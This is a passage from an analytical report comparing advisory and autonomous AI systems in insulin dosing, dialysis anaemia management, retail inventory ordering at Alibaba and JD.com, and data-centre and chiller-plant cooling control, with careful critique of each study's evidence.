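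The trial shows that software can match specialists who are paying close attention, which matters most to patients who rarely see a specialist. Because both groups received regular advice, it doesn't show how much advice adds to what patients achieve alone.

Software also matched senior endocrinologists in a hospital trial of 149 adults with type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin. Dosing lasted only five days, according to EMJ's *Is AI Safe and Effective in T2D Insulin Titration?*. The trial's main finding was again non-inferiority, although the title of another summary, Epocrates' *AI-assisted insulin titration improves glycemic control in type 2 diabetes* (2025), suggests a larger success.

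Results are mixed when the patient receives the advice and decides on each dose. Unsworth and colleagues compared software that learned from a person's earlier doses with an ordinary calculator, each used for 12 weeks. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that the share of daytime spent in the target glucose range rose by 0.1 percentage points with the learning software and 1.9 with the calculator, not a significant difference. Participants accepted 78.7% of the learning software's meal doses and 93.5% of the calculator's, and they reduced the learning software's doses by more. Low adherence may have kept the software from performing better, or participants may have rejected its doses because they were poor. With 33 people in the analysis, the trial can't separate these explanations.

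*Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a systematic review, describes another trial without a significant gain, in which Bisio and colleagues gave real-time dosing advice to people who injected insulin. Weekly advice did better in *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults*, a 12-week trial of 84 adults. HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over about three months, fell from 8.6% to 8.1% with the software and from 8.6% to 8.5% with an ordinary calculator. The estimated benefit was 0.40 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.75, so the true benefit could be large or almost nothing.

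The calculator is itself a simple advisory system, so these trials compare better advice with basic advice. They probably understate how much advice would help someone who has none.

### Trials of automatic insulin delivery

*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and Beck, 2019) reports a test of an insulin pump that responds to readings from a glucose sensor. The software adjusted background insulin and gave correction doses automatically, while users still dosed for their meals. The trial had 168 participants aged 14 to 71. For 26 weeks, 112 used the automatic system and 56 used a pump and sensor without the automatic control.

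Time in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with the automatic system and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gain was 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day. Time below 70 mg/dl also fell, by about 13 minutes a day, so the system reduced high glucose without increasing low glucose. No one in either group had a severe episode of low glucose.

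Smaller trials in which each participant used both treatments found similar gains. Time in range was 10.5 percentage points higher with closed-loop delivery among 29 adults in *Day-and-night glycaemic control with closed-loop insulin delivery versus conventional insulin pump therapy*. Among 36 adults in *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump*, time in range was 69% with closed-loop delivery and 61% with the sensor-augmented pump, while time with low glucose was 1.6% and 3.5%, respectively.

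Some automated insulin systems don't need the user to dose for meals. *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy in adults* tested one in 26 people with type 2 diabetes who were on dialysis. Their glucose was within a target range slightly narrower than usual for 52.8% of the time with the system and 37.7% with standard insulin treatment.

All of these trials compare A with something close to H, but the comparison groups probably had some advice, because pumps usually include a dose calculator. The 71% that Brown and colleagues achieved with automation can't be fairly compared with the 50% that Nimri and colleagues achieved with advice, because their participants differed in age and in how well they controlled their glucose to begin with. *The Artificial Pancreas and Type 1 Diabetes*, a review, warns that such differences rule out comparisons between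 studies even when both test automatic systems.

The two kinds of software also do different jobs. Nimri and colleagues' software reviewed the settings eight or nine times in six months. An automatic pump with a sensor that takes a reading every five minutes can change the dose about 52,000 times in the same period. A patient could benefit from both, with occasional advice on the settings and automatic control in between.

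Brown and colleagues found that the automatic group spent 11 percentage points more time in range during the day and 17 points more between midnight and 6 a.m. About a third of the total gain thus came in a quarter of the day. A sleeping person can't approve a dose, so this is some of the best clinical evidence for the strong claim that better advice can't capture the whole gain. It is not conclusive, because people don't eat while asleep, which makes glucose easier to control, and because better advice on overnight settings might have captured part of the difference. The other two thirds of the gain also came during the day, when people could have acted on advice.

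A partly automatic pump may provide some of the benefit. The review cites a meta-analysis by Zeng and colleagues (2022) of 17 short trials of pumps that automatically deliver two hormones, one to lower glucose and one to raise it. These pumps increased time in range by 16.1 percentage points over pumps without automation, but by only 6.9 points over pumps that stop insulin when they predict low glucose. The two estimates come from different trials, so the difference between them is only suggestive. A pump that automates only the stopping of insulin reverses the roles in exception review, since the person handles routine doses and the software intervenes when there is danger.

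Automation also brought a failure that affected many people at once. In March 2019 Brown and colleagues found a software error that could stop insulin for several hours or deliver a wrong dose on restarting, so they switched off automatic control for 33 participants for up to four weeks until an update was ready. Nobody suffered serious harm, and the published results include the weeks without automation. Those participants had run their own pumps before and could do so again, but someone who has used automatic delivery for ten years might find that harder.

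The main measure in this trial has the same weakness as in the anaesthesia trials, because it comes from the sensor that the software uses to control treatment. But Brown and colleagues also measured HbA1c in a laboratory, and it was 0.33 percentage points lower with the automatic system. Lower HbA1c is associated with less eye and kidney damage over many years, so this result is a better reason to expect a health benefit than steadier sensor readings would be. The trial lasted six months, which is too short to observe that benefit directly.

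### Anaemia and months of delay

Healthy kidneys make a hormone that stimulates the bone marrow to produce red blood cells. People whose kidneys have failed make too little of it and become anaemic. Those on haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood several times a week, usually receive a substitute such as darbepoetin, together with iron. Doctors judge the dose by the level of haemoglobin in the blood, the protein in red cells that carries oxygen, and commonly aim for 10 to 12 g/dl.

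A new dose changes how many red cells the marrow makes, and those cells survive for months. Suppose a patient has a haemoglobin of 9.8, a higher dose adds 0.1 a week, and the extra cells live for 12 weeks. Haemoglobin will rise for 12 weeks and settle at 11.0. After four weeks it will have reached only 10.2, and a doctor who doubles the dose increase then will eventually push it to 12.2, above the target range. Barbieri, Bolzoni and colleagues (2016), in *Performance of a Predictive Model for Long-Term Hemoglobin Response to Darbepoetin*, therefore built a model to predict the response three months ahead.

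That work contributed to the Anemia Control Model, an advisory system from the dialysis company Fresenius Medical Care. *Usage of the Anemia Control Model Is Associated with Reduced Hospitalization Risk* (Garbelli, Baro Salvador and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Each month the software simulates a patient's future haemoglobin under a range of doses, scores each result against the clinical targets and recommends the dose with the highest score. A doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation. Waiting a day for the doctor's decision hardly affects control because the cycle lasts a month, as the theory of delayed feedback implies.

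Barbieri and colleagues (2016) evaluated the AI decision-support system in an observational study of 752 patients at three clinics in different countries. They compared 12 months of ordinary care with the following 12 months, when doctors received the software's advice. The share of haemoglobin readings in the target range rose from 70.6% to 76.6%, while the median dose of darbepoetin fell by 27%. When doctors accepted the advice, 83.2% of the readings that followed were in range.

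A before-and-after study can't rule out other changes at the clinics between the two years. Bucalo, Barbieri and colleagues (2018), in *El modelo de control de anemia*, used a stronger design at two Spanish clinics, where doctors had the software for six months, worked without it for six months, and then had it again. The share of readings in range fell from 78.2% to 72.7% when the software was removed and rose to 80.9% when it returned, a pattern that a steady improvement in care would not produce.

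Seasonal differences might have affected the results, however. Both periods with the software ran from May to October, and the middle period, without it, ran from November to April. Infections are more common in winter, cause inflammation and weaken the response to the drug, and patients' blood tests did show more inflammation in the middle period than in the last. The periods are also hard to compare because doses affect haemoglobin for about three months, so roughly half of each six-month period still reflected decisions from the period before. Luo and colleagues could solve the same problem at the chiller plants by discarding two hours of data.

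### Accepted and rejected advice

Bucalo and colleagues also compared results by what the doctor did with the advice. The doses are monthly medians of darbepoetin.

| Doctor's response | Readings, first period | In range | Dose | Readings, last period | In range | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 697 | 85% | 10 µg | 950 | 86% | 20 µg |
| Rejected | 180 | 68% | 60 µg | 8 | 38% | 240 µg |
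| No advice available | 239 | 65% | 30 µg | 214 | 59% | 60 µg |

In the first period, the share of haemoglobin readings in range was 17 percentage points higher after accepted advice than after rejected advice. Doctors didn't choose at random which advice to reject, so this doesn't show that rejecting the advice caused the difference. The median dose after rejected advice was six times the median after accepted advice. Some doctors may have rejected advice because they wanted to prescribe more, but people on high doses also tend to respond poorly to the drug, so their haemoglobin is hard to control whatever the doctor does.

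Suppose a clinic has 100 stable patients with 90% of readings in range and 50 unstable patients with 65% in range, regardless of who chooses the dose. If doctors accept advice for 90% of the stable patients and half of the unstable ones, 85% of readings will be in range after accepted advice and 72% after rejected advice. The advice has no effect, but it appears to raise the share of readings in range by 12 percentage points because doctors accept it more often for stable patients. The commercial trials avoided this problem by blocking overrides at random.

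The last period provides a better comparison, because doctors had come to trust the software and accepted 99% of its advice, up from 79%. Among all readings for which the software had given advice, the share in range rose from 81.8% to 85.8%. The use of catheters for dialysis, which goes with worse control, had fallen by then, but adjusting for that removes only about half a point of the four-point rise. Some of the rejected advice was therefore probably worth following, since the share should have stayed the same if rejections had only marked out the difficult patients. The evidence is modest, because the clinics had only about 200 patients and other things may have changed within the year.

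Doctors followed 99% of the software's recommendations in the last period, so prescribing every recommended dose automatically would have changed only eight of 958 doses. Automatic prescribing could not have improved control much, which is strong evidence against a general limit on what advice can achieve in slow treatments. Most of the readings that were still out of range (131 of 224) followed accepted advice, and carrying out the same advice automatically would not have changed them. Control was worse among patients for whom the software had no recommendation, for example because of a recent transfusion or missed dialysis sessions, but an autonomous system would have had to pass these patients to a doctor anyway. Doctors who accept 99% of recommendations may also have stopped checking them.

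### Haemoglobin and health

Bucalo and colleagues could not show that better haemoglobin control kept patients out of hospital or alive for longer, which would be its most important benefits. Cardiovascular events fell from each period to the next, whether or not doctors had the software, and the study was too small and short to determine whether better control had these effects.

Garbelli and colleagues studied a much larger group of patients at Fresenius clinics in ten European countries. They matched about 1,950 patients whose doctors had accepted more than 65% of the software's advice with similar patients at clinics that didn't use the software. Over the next year, the first group had 74.3 hospital admissions per 100 patient-years and the second had 86.7. Deaths did not differ significantly.

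This comparison leaves out patients whose doctors often disagreed with the software, which is also the flaw in comparing accepted with rejected advice. Matching corrects for this only as far as the clinics' records describe what the doctors saw. The groups also differed in treatment, with about 75% of the software group receiving haemodiafiltration, a more intensive form of dialysis, compared with 19.5% of the others. Garbelli and colleagues could not adjust for this because the clinics with the software were largely the ones that offered it. Many of the paper's authors also work for the company that makes the software. The lower admission rate can't show that the software kept anyone out of hospital, but it is a reason to run a randomised trial.

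Trials that measure only haemoglobin call for caution because of the history of the target range. Doctors once hoped that raising dialysis patients' haemoglobin to a normal level would make them healthier. According to the registry entry for *Use of a Novel Artificial Intelligence Assisted Platform to Assess Optimal Dosing* (2021), large randomised trials found that this raised the risk of blood clots. Guidelines then set an upper limit as well as a lower one. Software that kept every patient at a normal level before those trials would have controlled haemoglobin very well while increasing the number of patients with clots.

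## Inventory systems whose orders became final

Doctors at the Spanish dialysis clinics came to accept almost all of the software's advice, but buyers at large online retailers have been harder to persuade. When the Chinese retailer JD.com piloted a new ordering system in 2020, managers at first accepted only 14% of its recommended orders, by value, without changes (Hu, Qi and colleagues, 2024, *Supercharged by Advanced Analytics, JD.com Attains Agility, Resilience, and Shared Value*). JD.com first tried to persuade its buyers, while its rival Alibaba tested orders that buyers could not change.

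### Alibaba's buyers and its algorithms

Alibaba's buyers traditionally received recommendations they could ignore. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a new arrangement in which the algorithm's orders were final. The first test began in April 2020 at a Shanghai branch of Alibaba's supermarket chain, according to Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*. A longer trial ran from August 2020 to November 2021 at Tmall Mart, an online store supplied from regional warehouses. Customers who find a product sold out there usually buy it elsewhere, so shortages lose the company sales.

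The algorithms had lower out-of-stock rates than the buyers and held less stock. A retailer can easily improve one of these at the expense of the other, so improving both is a better sign of good ordering than improving either alone.

Buyers normally had recommendations, so the trial was closer to a comparison of autonomous software with advised buyers than with unaided ones. This makes it unusual, but the two arms probably used different software. The new algorithms learned how suppliers respond to large orders, which Liu and colleagues say earlier research on inventory control had ignored. Part of the gain may therefore have come from better software, and Alibaba could have offered that software's orders as advice.

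### Larger orders and more sellouts

During the pandemic, the products that buyers managed had both larger orders and more sellouts, although a larger order normally makes a sellout less likely. Linwei Xin, one of the researchers, told Chicago Booth that this happened mainly because large orders took longer to arrive when every retailer wanted stock at once. He said the algorithm could estimate, for example, that doubling an order might lengthen the wait by 30% and reduce the share of the order that the supplier delivered by 20%.

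Suppose a warehouse has 100 units of a product, sells 10 a day and normally waits 10 days for a delivery. If the buyer orders 100 units, they arrive just as the old stock runs out. A worried buyer who orders 200 instead will receive 160 after 13 days. The warehouse will have nothing to sell for three days and then 160 units in stock, compared with 70 at that point if the buyer had placed the smaller order. Panic buying can thus cause both a shortage and a surplus, and the larger orders add to the bullwhip effect further up the supply chain.

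Alibaba's algorithms had to learn how suppliers react, which most of the simulated supply chains left out. Liu and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with fictitious play, a method from game theory in which each side repeatedly chooses its best response to how the other has behaved so far. The algorithm could detect that suppliers were behaving differently during a lockdown and avoid orders that would arrive late and incomplete.

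The comparison would be misleading if the human buyers managed the products that people hoarded. Chicago Booth describes a competition between human and algorithmic buyers but not how Alibaba assigned products to each side. By the end of the trial, the algorithms managed all the slow-moving products. If the human buyers had mostly everyday goods such as toilet paper, those goods would probably have had larger orders and more sellouts during a lockdown no matter who ordered them. Random assignment within each type of product would rule out this explanation.

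Even if the buyers' decisions caused the sellouts, better advice might have prevented some of them. An advisory system could have shown that an order for 200 units would arrive three days later and 40 units short, though a frightened buyer might still have ignored it. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* found that store managers order more than recommended even in calmer times. This finding is better evidence that advice falls short in practice than that no advice could have worked.

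### Dividing the products

By November 2021, algorithms were ordering more than half of Tmall's products. Tmall's buyers still ordered the fast-moving products, which sell every day, while the algorithms ordered slow-moving ones such as toilet brushes. These each bring in little money, but a store needs them to offer a wide choice, and forecasting demand for them takes time.

Before the change, one buyer might have managed thousands of products, and Xin says the number per buyer fell by 70%. A buyer who spent a 40-hour week on 2,000 products would have 72 seconds for each, compared with four minutes each for 600 products. Some of the benefit of automation could therefore appear in the products that people still managed, and comparing them with the automated products would miss it.

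This is a form of exception review (AE) in which the company assigns whole groups of products in advance instead of having software refer individual orders. It is easy to run, but it assumes that buyers' private information is most useful for the fastest-selling products. In the American car-parts trial, buyers did better than the software on new parts and worse on mature ones, which suggests that a product's age may be as good a criterion as how fast it sells.

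The researchers estimated that for goods with sales of $10 million a day, the simpler of two algorithms could add $19 million a year to profit (about 0.5% of annual sales), and the one that modelled suppliers could add $31 million (about 0.8%). The $12 million difference suggests that knowing how suppliers react was worth a lot, although these are estimates of potential gains.

### How DeepStock chooses an order

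Alibaba's early learning system needed a separate model for each group of similar products and a dedicated team of scientists to keep the models up to date. Much of the range therefore stayed with conventional software, which forecasts demand and then calculates an order. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the single model that replaced both systems. By October 2025 it managed all the stock that Alibaba owns and sells on its Tmall platform, covering more than a million combinations of product and warehouse.

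For each combination, the software receives a list of the units in stock and the units due to arrive on each of the coming days. If a delivery takes *L* days, the list on day *t* is

*I*ₜ = (*I*ₜ⁰, *I*ₜ¹, …, *I*ₜᴸ⁻¹),

where *I*ₜ⁰ is the stock on hand and *I*ₜˡ is the amount due in *l* days. The software also receives data about the product and its likely demand, such as past sales, upcoming promotions and the season. A neural network, a mathematical function with adjustable parameters that the computer tunes during training, turns all this into a target, and the order is

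order = max{target − total inventory, 0}.

Total inventory includes everything already on order, so the formula subtracts in full what most beer-game players neglected.

Suppose a warehouse can order every four days and each delivery takes five. The next order can't arrive for nine days, so stock plus goods on order must last until then. If the warehouse sells 12 units a day, it needs 108 units, and a safety margin of 12 raises the target to 120. With 20 units in stock, 30 due in two days and 50 due in four, it already has 100 in stock or on order, so it orders 20. A program that counted only the 20 units in stock might order 100.

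The rule also keeps mistakes from accumulating. If a network chose orders directly and always ordered 20 units too many, the surplus would reach 200 after ten orders. If it instead set the target 20 units too high, the surplus would stay at 20, because the rule subtracts leftover stock from each new order.

A second rule calculates the target from recent and longer-term sales, short-term and longer-term forecasts, and a constant. The network sets the weight of each of these five inputs. This ties the size of an order to demand, so the same network can handle a product that sells 10 units a week and one that sells 10,000.

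Xie and colleagues tested the two rules on records of 5,000 products from early 2025. Removing them from the learning method that Alibaba eventually chose raised the share of days out of stock by 10.1 percentage points and the time stock was held by 6.1 days. A rival method depended much less on the rules. Without them, its share of days out of stock was 2.1 points higher than that of Alibaba's final version, but it held stock for 1.25 fewer days. Each method had only ten attempts at finding good training settings, each taking about a day, and the rules might have mattered less with a longer search.

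Xie and colleagues point out that the network could in principle learn to undo these rules. For example, it would order 500 units every time if it always set the target 500 above total inventory. Columbia Business School's article on the research calls the rules guardrails and describes the software as constrained, but the rules make such behaviour unlikely without forbidding it. A company that wanted a guardrail in the sense used here would need a separate limit on order size.

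### DeepStock in the field

Alibaba first tried the new software in July 2024 on 10% of its international products. It compared them with the other 90% using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. The pilot products' stockout rate fell by 0.83 percentage points relative to the others, and the average time stock spent in the warehouse fell by 9.53 days.

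The company had picked the pilot products because they were doing badly and had a lot of room to improve. Some would probably have recovered anyway, for example once a large surplus from one bad order had sold. Difference-in-differences removes changes that affect the pilot and comparison products equally, but not this kind of recovery.

In April 2025 Alibaba extended the software to all international products and 87% of domestic ones. Too few products remained on the old algorithms for a similar comparison, so the researchers simulated what those algorithms would have ordered that month. On average, the new software reduced the time in stock by one day for international products and two days for domestic ones, with no distinguishable change in stockouts. The international reduction was much smaller than the earlier 9.53 days, which suggests that the selection of products accounted for a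 large part of the earlier result.

| Change in days of stock, April 2025 | A+ (fastest-selling) | A | B | C | D | Z (slowest-selling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International products | −1.36 | −0.82 | −1.02 | −1.27 | – | – |
| Domestic products | −4.04 | −3.81 | −2.93 | −2.23 | −2.13 | −0.64 |

The largest domestic gains came from fast-moving products, which Alibaba had left to its buyers in 2021. But the table compares the new software with older algorithms, not with buyers who had advice, so it doesn't show that buyers were ordering these products badly. The old domestic algorithms were also cruder than the international ones, which partly explains why domestic products improved more.

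The simulation used Alibaba's actual delivery times from April, which were for orders placed by the new software. The earlier study had found that suppliers take longer to deliver large orders. If the old algorithms would have placed larger orders, their deliveries might have taken longer than in the simulation, and the comparison would then understate the new software's advantage.

The third result compares July and August 2025 with the same months of 2024, without a control group. International products spent 20% less time in stock, and stockouts reportedly didn't get noticeably worse. Xie and colleagues chose months without major promotions but acknowledge that many other things could have changed within the year. They offer the result mainly as reassurance that the software kept working after it was retrained. Alibaba aims to retrain it about every six weeks.

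Alibaba estimated that the April improvement would reduce its stock by 350 million yuan, or 7% of an assumed 5 billion yuan. That would save about 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs, which Columbia Business School converts to more than $1.8 million. This is small for a company of Alibaba's size, but it excludes any savings in warehouse space and staff time.

All three field results compare one version of A with another, so they don't measure how much of the gain advice would have produced. Approving every order would be difficult at this scale. In Alibaba's test data, each product typically came up for review every four or seven days. At that rate, a million combinations would require at least 140,000 decisions a day, and checking each for one minute would occupy about 300 people working eight-hour days. The delay from review would matter much less, because deliveries take days.

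### JD.com's two systems

JD.com's 2020 system only recommended orders, which a sales manager could accept, change or ignore. The developers showed managers simulation results and answered their questions before the pilot, and stayed in close contact with them while it ran. In two months, the share of order value that managers accepted unchanged rose from 14% to about 71%. The company called this share the "auto-replenishment" rate, although a manager still decided every order.

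These managers' low adherence could therefore change. The pilot covered only two categories, tea utensils and condiments, and managers may have been more willing to accept advice while the developers were watching. Some may also have stopped checking the advice. Still, JD.com greatly increased adherence while letting all managers keep their right to override.

The company extended the system to more than 9,000 products by October 2022. Compared with manual ordering, stockouts fell by 1% and stock fell from 25.8 days' worth of sales to 23.9. JD.com's finance department used a simple difference-in-differences calculation to estimate that the system added $41 million a year in revenue and saved $94.7 million in the cost of holding stock over the whole period. These results compare HA with H. If JD.com introduced the system first where it expected the best results, the estimates will be too high.

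*ORPR* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes JD.com's test of a newer system in September 2025. For 30 days, the system placed the orders for 331 snack products, while the company's existing algorithm placed them for similar products that the researchers had matched on demand and time in stock. The researchers also compared both groups with September 2024, when the existing algorithm placed the orders for both.

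| Measure | Test products against matched products, September 2025 | After allowing for differences in September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Time in stock | −5.27 days | −4.07 days |
| Share of days in stock | +2.29 points | +0.47 points |
| Cost of holding stock | −30% | About −15% |

The paper's abstract gives the first set of figures, but the second is more credible. The two sets imply that the test products already sold faster and ran out less often in 2024, so the matching hadn't made the groups equal. Most of the reduction in time in stock survives the correction, but only a fifth of the improvement in availability does. The last figure follows from the year-on-year changes, since the cost of holding stock rose by 3.7% for the test products and 22.05% for the others. (The researchers subtract one from the other and report a reduction of 18.35%.)

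JD.com's managers chose the test products partly because staff rarely changed the software's orders for them. This kept human decisions from obscuring the comparison of the two algorithms, but it excluded the products for which staff intervene most, where a person's private information may be most valuable and making orders final would be riskiest. As at Alibaba, the test compared two algorithms and had no arm in which managers received advice from the new one.

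### What people still decide

Alibaba's buyers still managed some products themselves in 2021, partly because of promotions. According to Chicago Booth, an algorithm couldn't manage products with frequent promotions and price changes alone because they required coordination with departments such as marketing. DeepStock now accounts for upcoming promotions when it sets a target, but someone still has to plan the promotion and record it early enough for the stock to arrive.

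JD.com's new inventory system ordered too little stock before major sales because its training data came mostly from ordinary weeks. The researchers trained it further on a small set of experts' decisions, but the experts did not approve any of its orders. In a simulation using data from one past promotion, the extra training made the system hold more stock and lose fewer sales. The combined cost of stock and lost sales was 11.2% lower than with the existing algorithm, compared with 9.9% lower without the experts' examples.

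Emergencies also need people's attention, and software can help decide when to involve them. In 2022 JD.com introduced a system that graded each district by how many days it would take to clear its outstanding customer orders. An early version used a single day's figure, so grades kept changing, for instance when all the workers had to take Covid tests. JD.com then required the figure to stay high for two days, which reduced false alarms but delayed real ones. At the first level of alarm, the replenishment department had to check whether suppliers could still deliver.

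People also have to decide what the software should aim for. In its 2025 tests, Alibaba treated a one-percentage-point drop in stockouts as worth about two extra days of stock. By that standard, a policy that needs three extra days of stock to achieve that drop isn't worthwhile, but it would be if managers valued the drop at four days. Training can find the best orders for a given trade-off but can't determine what the trade-off should be, and a poor choice would affect every product the software orders.

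JD.com's researchers used past behaviour to infer how much stock managers preferred to hold. Instead of asking managers for a number, they selected training examples that matched how long the company's goods had actually stayed in stock. This method risks making an old habit the software's goal. If managers had held too much stock for years because they feared blame for empty shelves, the examples would include that excess.

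Suppliers are harder to build into the software. Xin notes that they may share inside information that an algorithm can't capture, and may find it "weird" to have no person to deal with. Columbia Business School concludes that the future of AI in operations lies in encoding human judgement rather than replacing it. Encoding works for knowledge that stays true, such as the need to subtract goods on order, but if a supplier mentions on the phone that a factory will close next week, the buyer still needs a way to enter that fact or stop the order.

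## Cooling systems and industrial plants under advice and under direct control

The settings of cooling equipment may need to change every few minutes, unlike a retailer's orders. Google has used software in its data centres both to recommend cooling settings, which operators then applied, and to control the cooling directly.

### Google's advisory system

A data centre is a building full of computer servers, which turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Engineers rate its efficiency by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy used by the whole building divided by the energy used by the computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.12, the building uses 12 units of energy on overhead for every 100 used by the computing equipment.

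*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the first system. DeepMind trained a group of neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict the average future power usage effectiveness (PUE). Two more groups of networks predicted the data centre's temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the software could check whether a promising action would break an operating limit.

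Evans and Gao report that the system consistently cut cooling energy by 40% at a live data centre, although they also write "up to 40 percent". They report a 15% reduction in total overhead, which implies that cooling made up 37.5% of the overhead. A data centre with a PUE of 1.12 uses 12 units of overhead energy for every 100 units used by its computing equipment, so cooling would use 4.5 units at that share. Cutting this by 40% would reduce total energy use from 112 units to 110.2, or by 1.6%.

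Their main evidence is a graph of one test day, when PUE fell sharply after the developers switched the software's control on and rose again after they switched it off. This suggests that the software lowered PUE, but one day is too short to show how long the savings would last. Staff may also follow recommendations more closely during a test than they would a year later. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), a 2018 paper by Lazic and colleagues criticised the 40% claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

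### From recommendations to direct control

Google's operators told the developers they had learned useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines. But carrying them out took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether Google could get similar savings without implementing the recommendations by hand. Gamble and Gao, who report this, don't say how many hours the work took or how many recommendations the operators followed.

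The system that replaced it reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. Its neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software discards low-confidence actions and any that would break the operators' safety limits. It then picks the action with the lowest predicted energy use and sends it from Google's cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against a separate set of limits before carrying it out.

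The second check protects the data centre if the cloud software has an outdated limit or sends a faulty instruction. Neither check would stop a wasteful action that stays within the limits. Google also monitors the system continuously and keeps the cloud software in constant contact with the equipment. If the software breaks a safety limit, control moves automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators can switch off AI control at any time, and the older rules then take over.

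At launch, the system improved cooling efficiency by 12% over historical performance, and after nine months the improvement was about 30%. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to growth in the training data from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. The weather may also have contributed. The record runs from September 2017 to July 2018, and one operator said the software had learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water. The published graph shows a trailing twelve-month average, but the system had run for only nine months, so the mix of seasons in that average was still changing.

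### Why 40% and 30% are not comparable

| | Advisory system | Direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Reported improvement | 40% | 12% at launch, about 30% after nine months |
| Measure | Energy used for cooling | Energy used per ton of cooling |
| Comparison | Apparently the same site with the software off | Historical performance before AI control |
| Sites | One live data centre | Multiple data centres |
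| Operating limits | Limits on temperature and pressure | Deliberately narrower limits |

Google kept the autonomous software within a narrower operating range for safety, and expected to widen the range later. The restriction ruled out some savings that the software could have found, so the figures do not show that advice saves more energy than direct control.

The baseline is a larger problem, because "before AI control" could mean before Google had any AI system or during the years when operators were following the system's advice. Suppose cooling used 100 units of energy before 2016 and 60 with advice, ignoring the other differences between the two figures. A 30% improvement would bring energy use to 70 if measured from the original level, which is worse than advice achieved, or to 42 if measured from the level with advice, which is much better.

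Google reported both figures itself and didn't publish a side-by-side test of the two arrangements, so we can't tell from this case whether direct control saved more energy. It does show that following the advice took work, since the operators gave that as their reason for wanting a change. Some of the benefit of advice may also have lasted after the recommendations stopped, because operators who have learned to spread the load across more machines can keep doing so.

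### How a learned controller chooses settings

Luo and colleagues describe their chiller-plant software as similar to the software in Google's data centres, and explain in much more detail how theirs works. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* doesn't count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it might be a form of predictive control. That distinction matters little here, since either kind of software can give advice or act on its own.

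The chiller-plant software used ten neural networks that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. Each predicted the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes and 24 readings, such as water temperatures, that had to stay within limits. When the networks' predictions for an action differed widely, the software treated the action's effect as uncertain.

Every five minutes, the software generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied its guardrails. For a reading with an upper limit *u*, it kept a combination only if

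μ + σ ≤ *u*,

where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F. The software would reject an action with a predicted temperature of 44.5°F and a standard deviation of 0.8, because the sum is 45.3. It would keep one with a prediction of 44.8°F and a standard deviation of 0.1. Among the remaining combinations, it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding the standard deviation as a penalty for uncertainty.

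In 5% of its decisions, about 14 a day, the software instead tried settings that looked promising but had uncertain effects, so that it could learn from the results. The plant's old rules had rarely varied the settings, so networks trained on those records ignored them and predicted energy use from conditions such as the weather. Luo and colleagues had about ten times as much data from the old rules as from their own software, but they got better predictions by training on the software's data alone.

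An advisory system could recommend the same experiments, but operators might be reluctant to make 14 uncertain changes a day, especially if they are held responsible for any that go wrong. Direct control may therefore help software learn faster in a plant where past settings hardly varied. No trial has tested this by running the same software as an advisory system.

### Operating problems at the chiller plants

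Faulty thermometers inside the chillers read 2°F higher than the thermometer in the main pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The software learned that it could set a chiller to 47°F and still get 45°F water in the main pipe. An operator might have overridden this recommended setting because it was above the limit, which would have wasted some energy. But if a technician later corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would produce 47°F water, and the software would have to relearn the relationship. Luo and colleagues found sudden jumps in the readings after technicians recalibrated the sensors.

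Sometimes the limits conflicted and left the software with no permitted action, and Trane then had to switch it back on by hand. Engineers found that the old rules sometimes led to useful actions that the new software was forbidden to take, so they relaxed some of its limits. Other problems included missing data, sensors stuck at one value, and readings that were not in the same units as the limits.

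Direct control moved some of the work from operators to engineers. Luo and colleagues spent considerable time correcting data and revising limits with Trane and the building managers. A checklist from the first site made checking the data at the second much quicker, so the work per building might fall with experience. Without a count of hours, it is unclear whether the engineers' extra work was less than the operators' work in following advice.

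The software also learned only the decisions with fairly quick effects. Engineers wrote separate rules for how many chillers to run, because that choice had to hold for two hours. The learned part controlled settings that required planning 5 to 15 minutes ahead. The savings of 9% and 13% are therefore evidence about how well learning software handles coupled settings and frequent decisions, but not long delays.

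### Server rooms in China

Field tests of learned cooling control are still uncommon. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment. In one of the larger recent tests, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues controlled the units that blow cold air at the servers in two rooms of a commercial data centre in China (*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

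A room with 11 cooling units has 22 settings, because each unit has a fan speed and a cold-water valve. Normally, each unit has its own proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which adjusts the unit according to how far a reading is from its target, how long the error has lasted and how fast it is changing. The new software took over the fans and valves and coordinated the units.

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes software that replaces existing controllers from software that gives them targets. Luo and colleagues' software mostly chose targets at the chiller plants, and other controllers adjusted the equipment to meet them. An autonomous system can therefore leave much of the existing automation in place.

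The data centre's operator let the software run four cooling units at first, then six and finally all of them, without asking to approve every action. The table shows how much less energy the cooling units used, per unit of energy used by the servers, than they did under the PID controllers.

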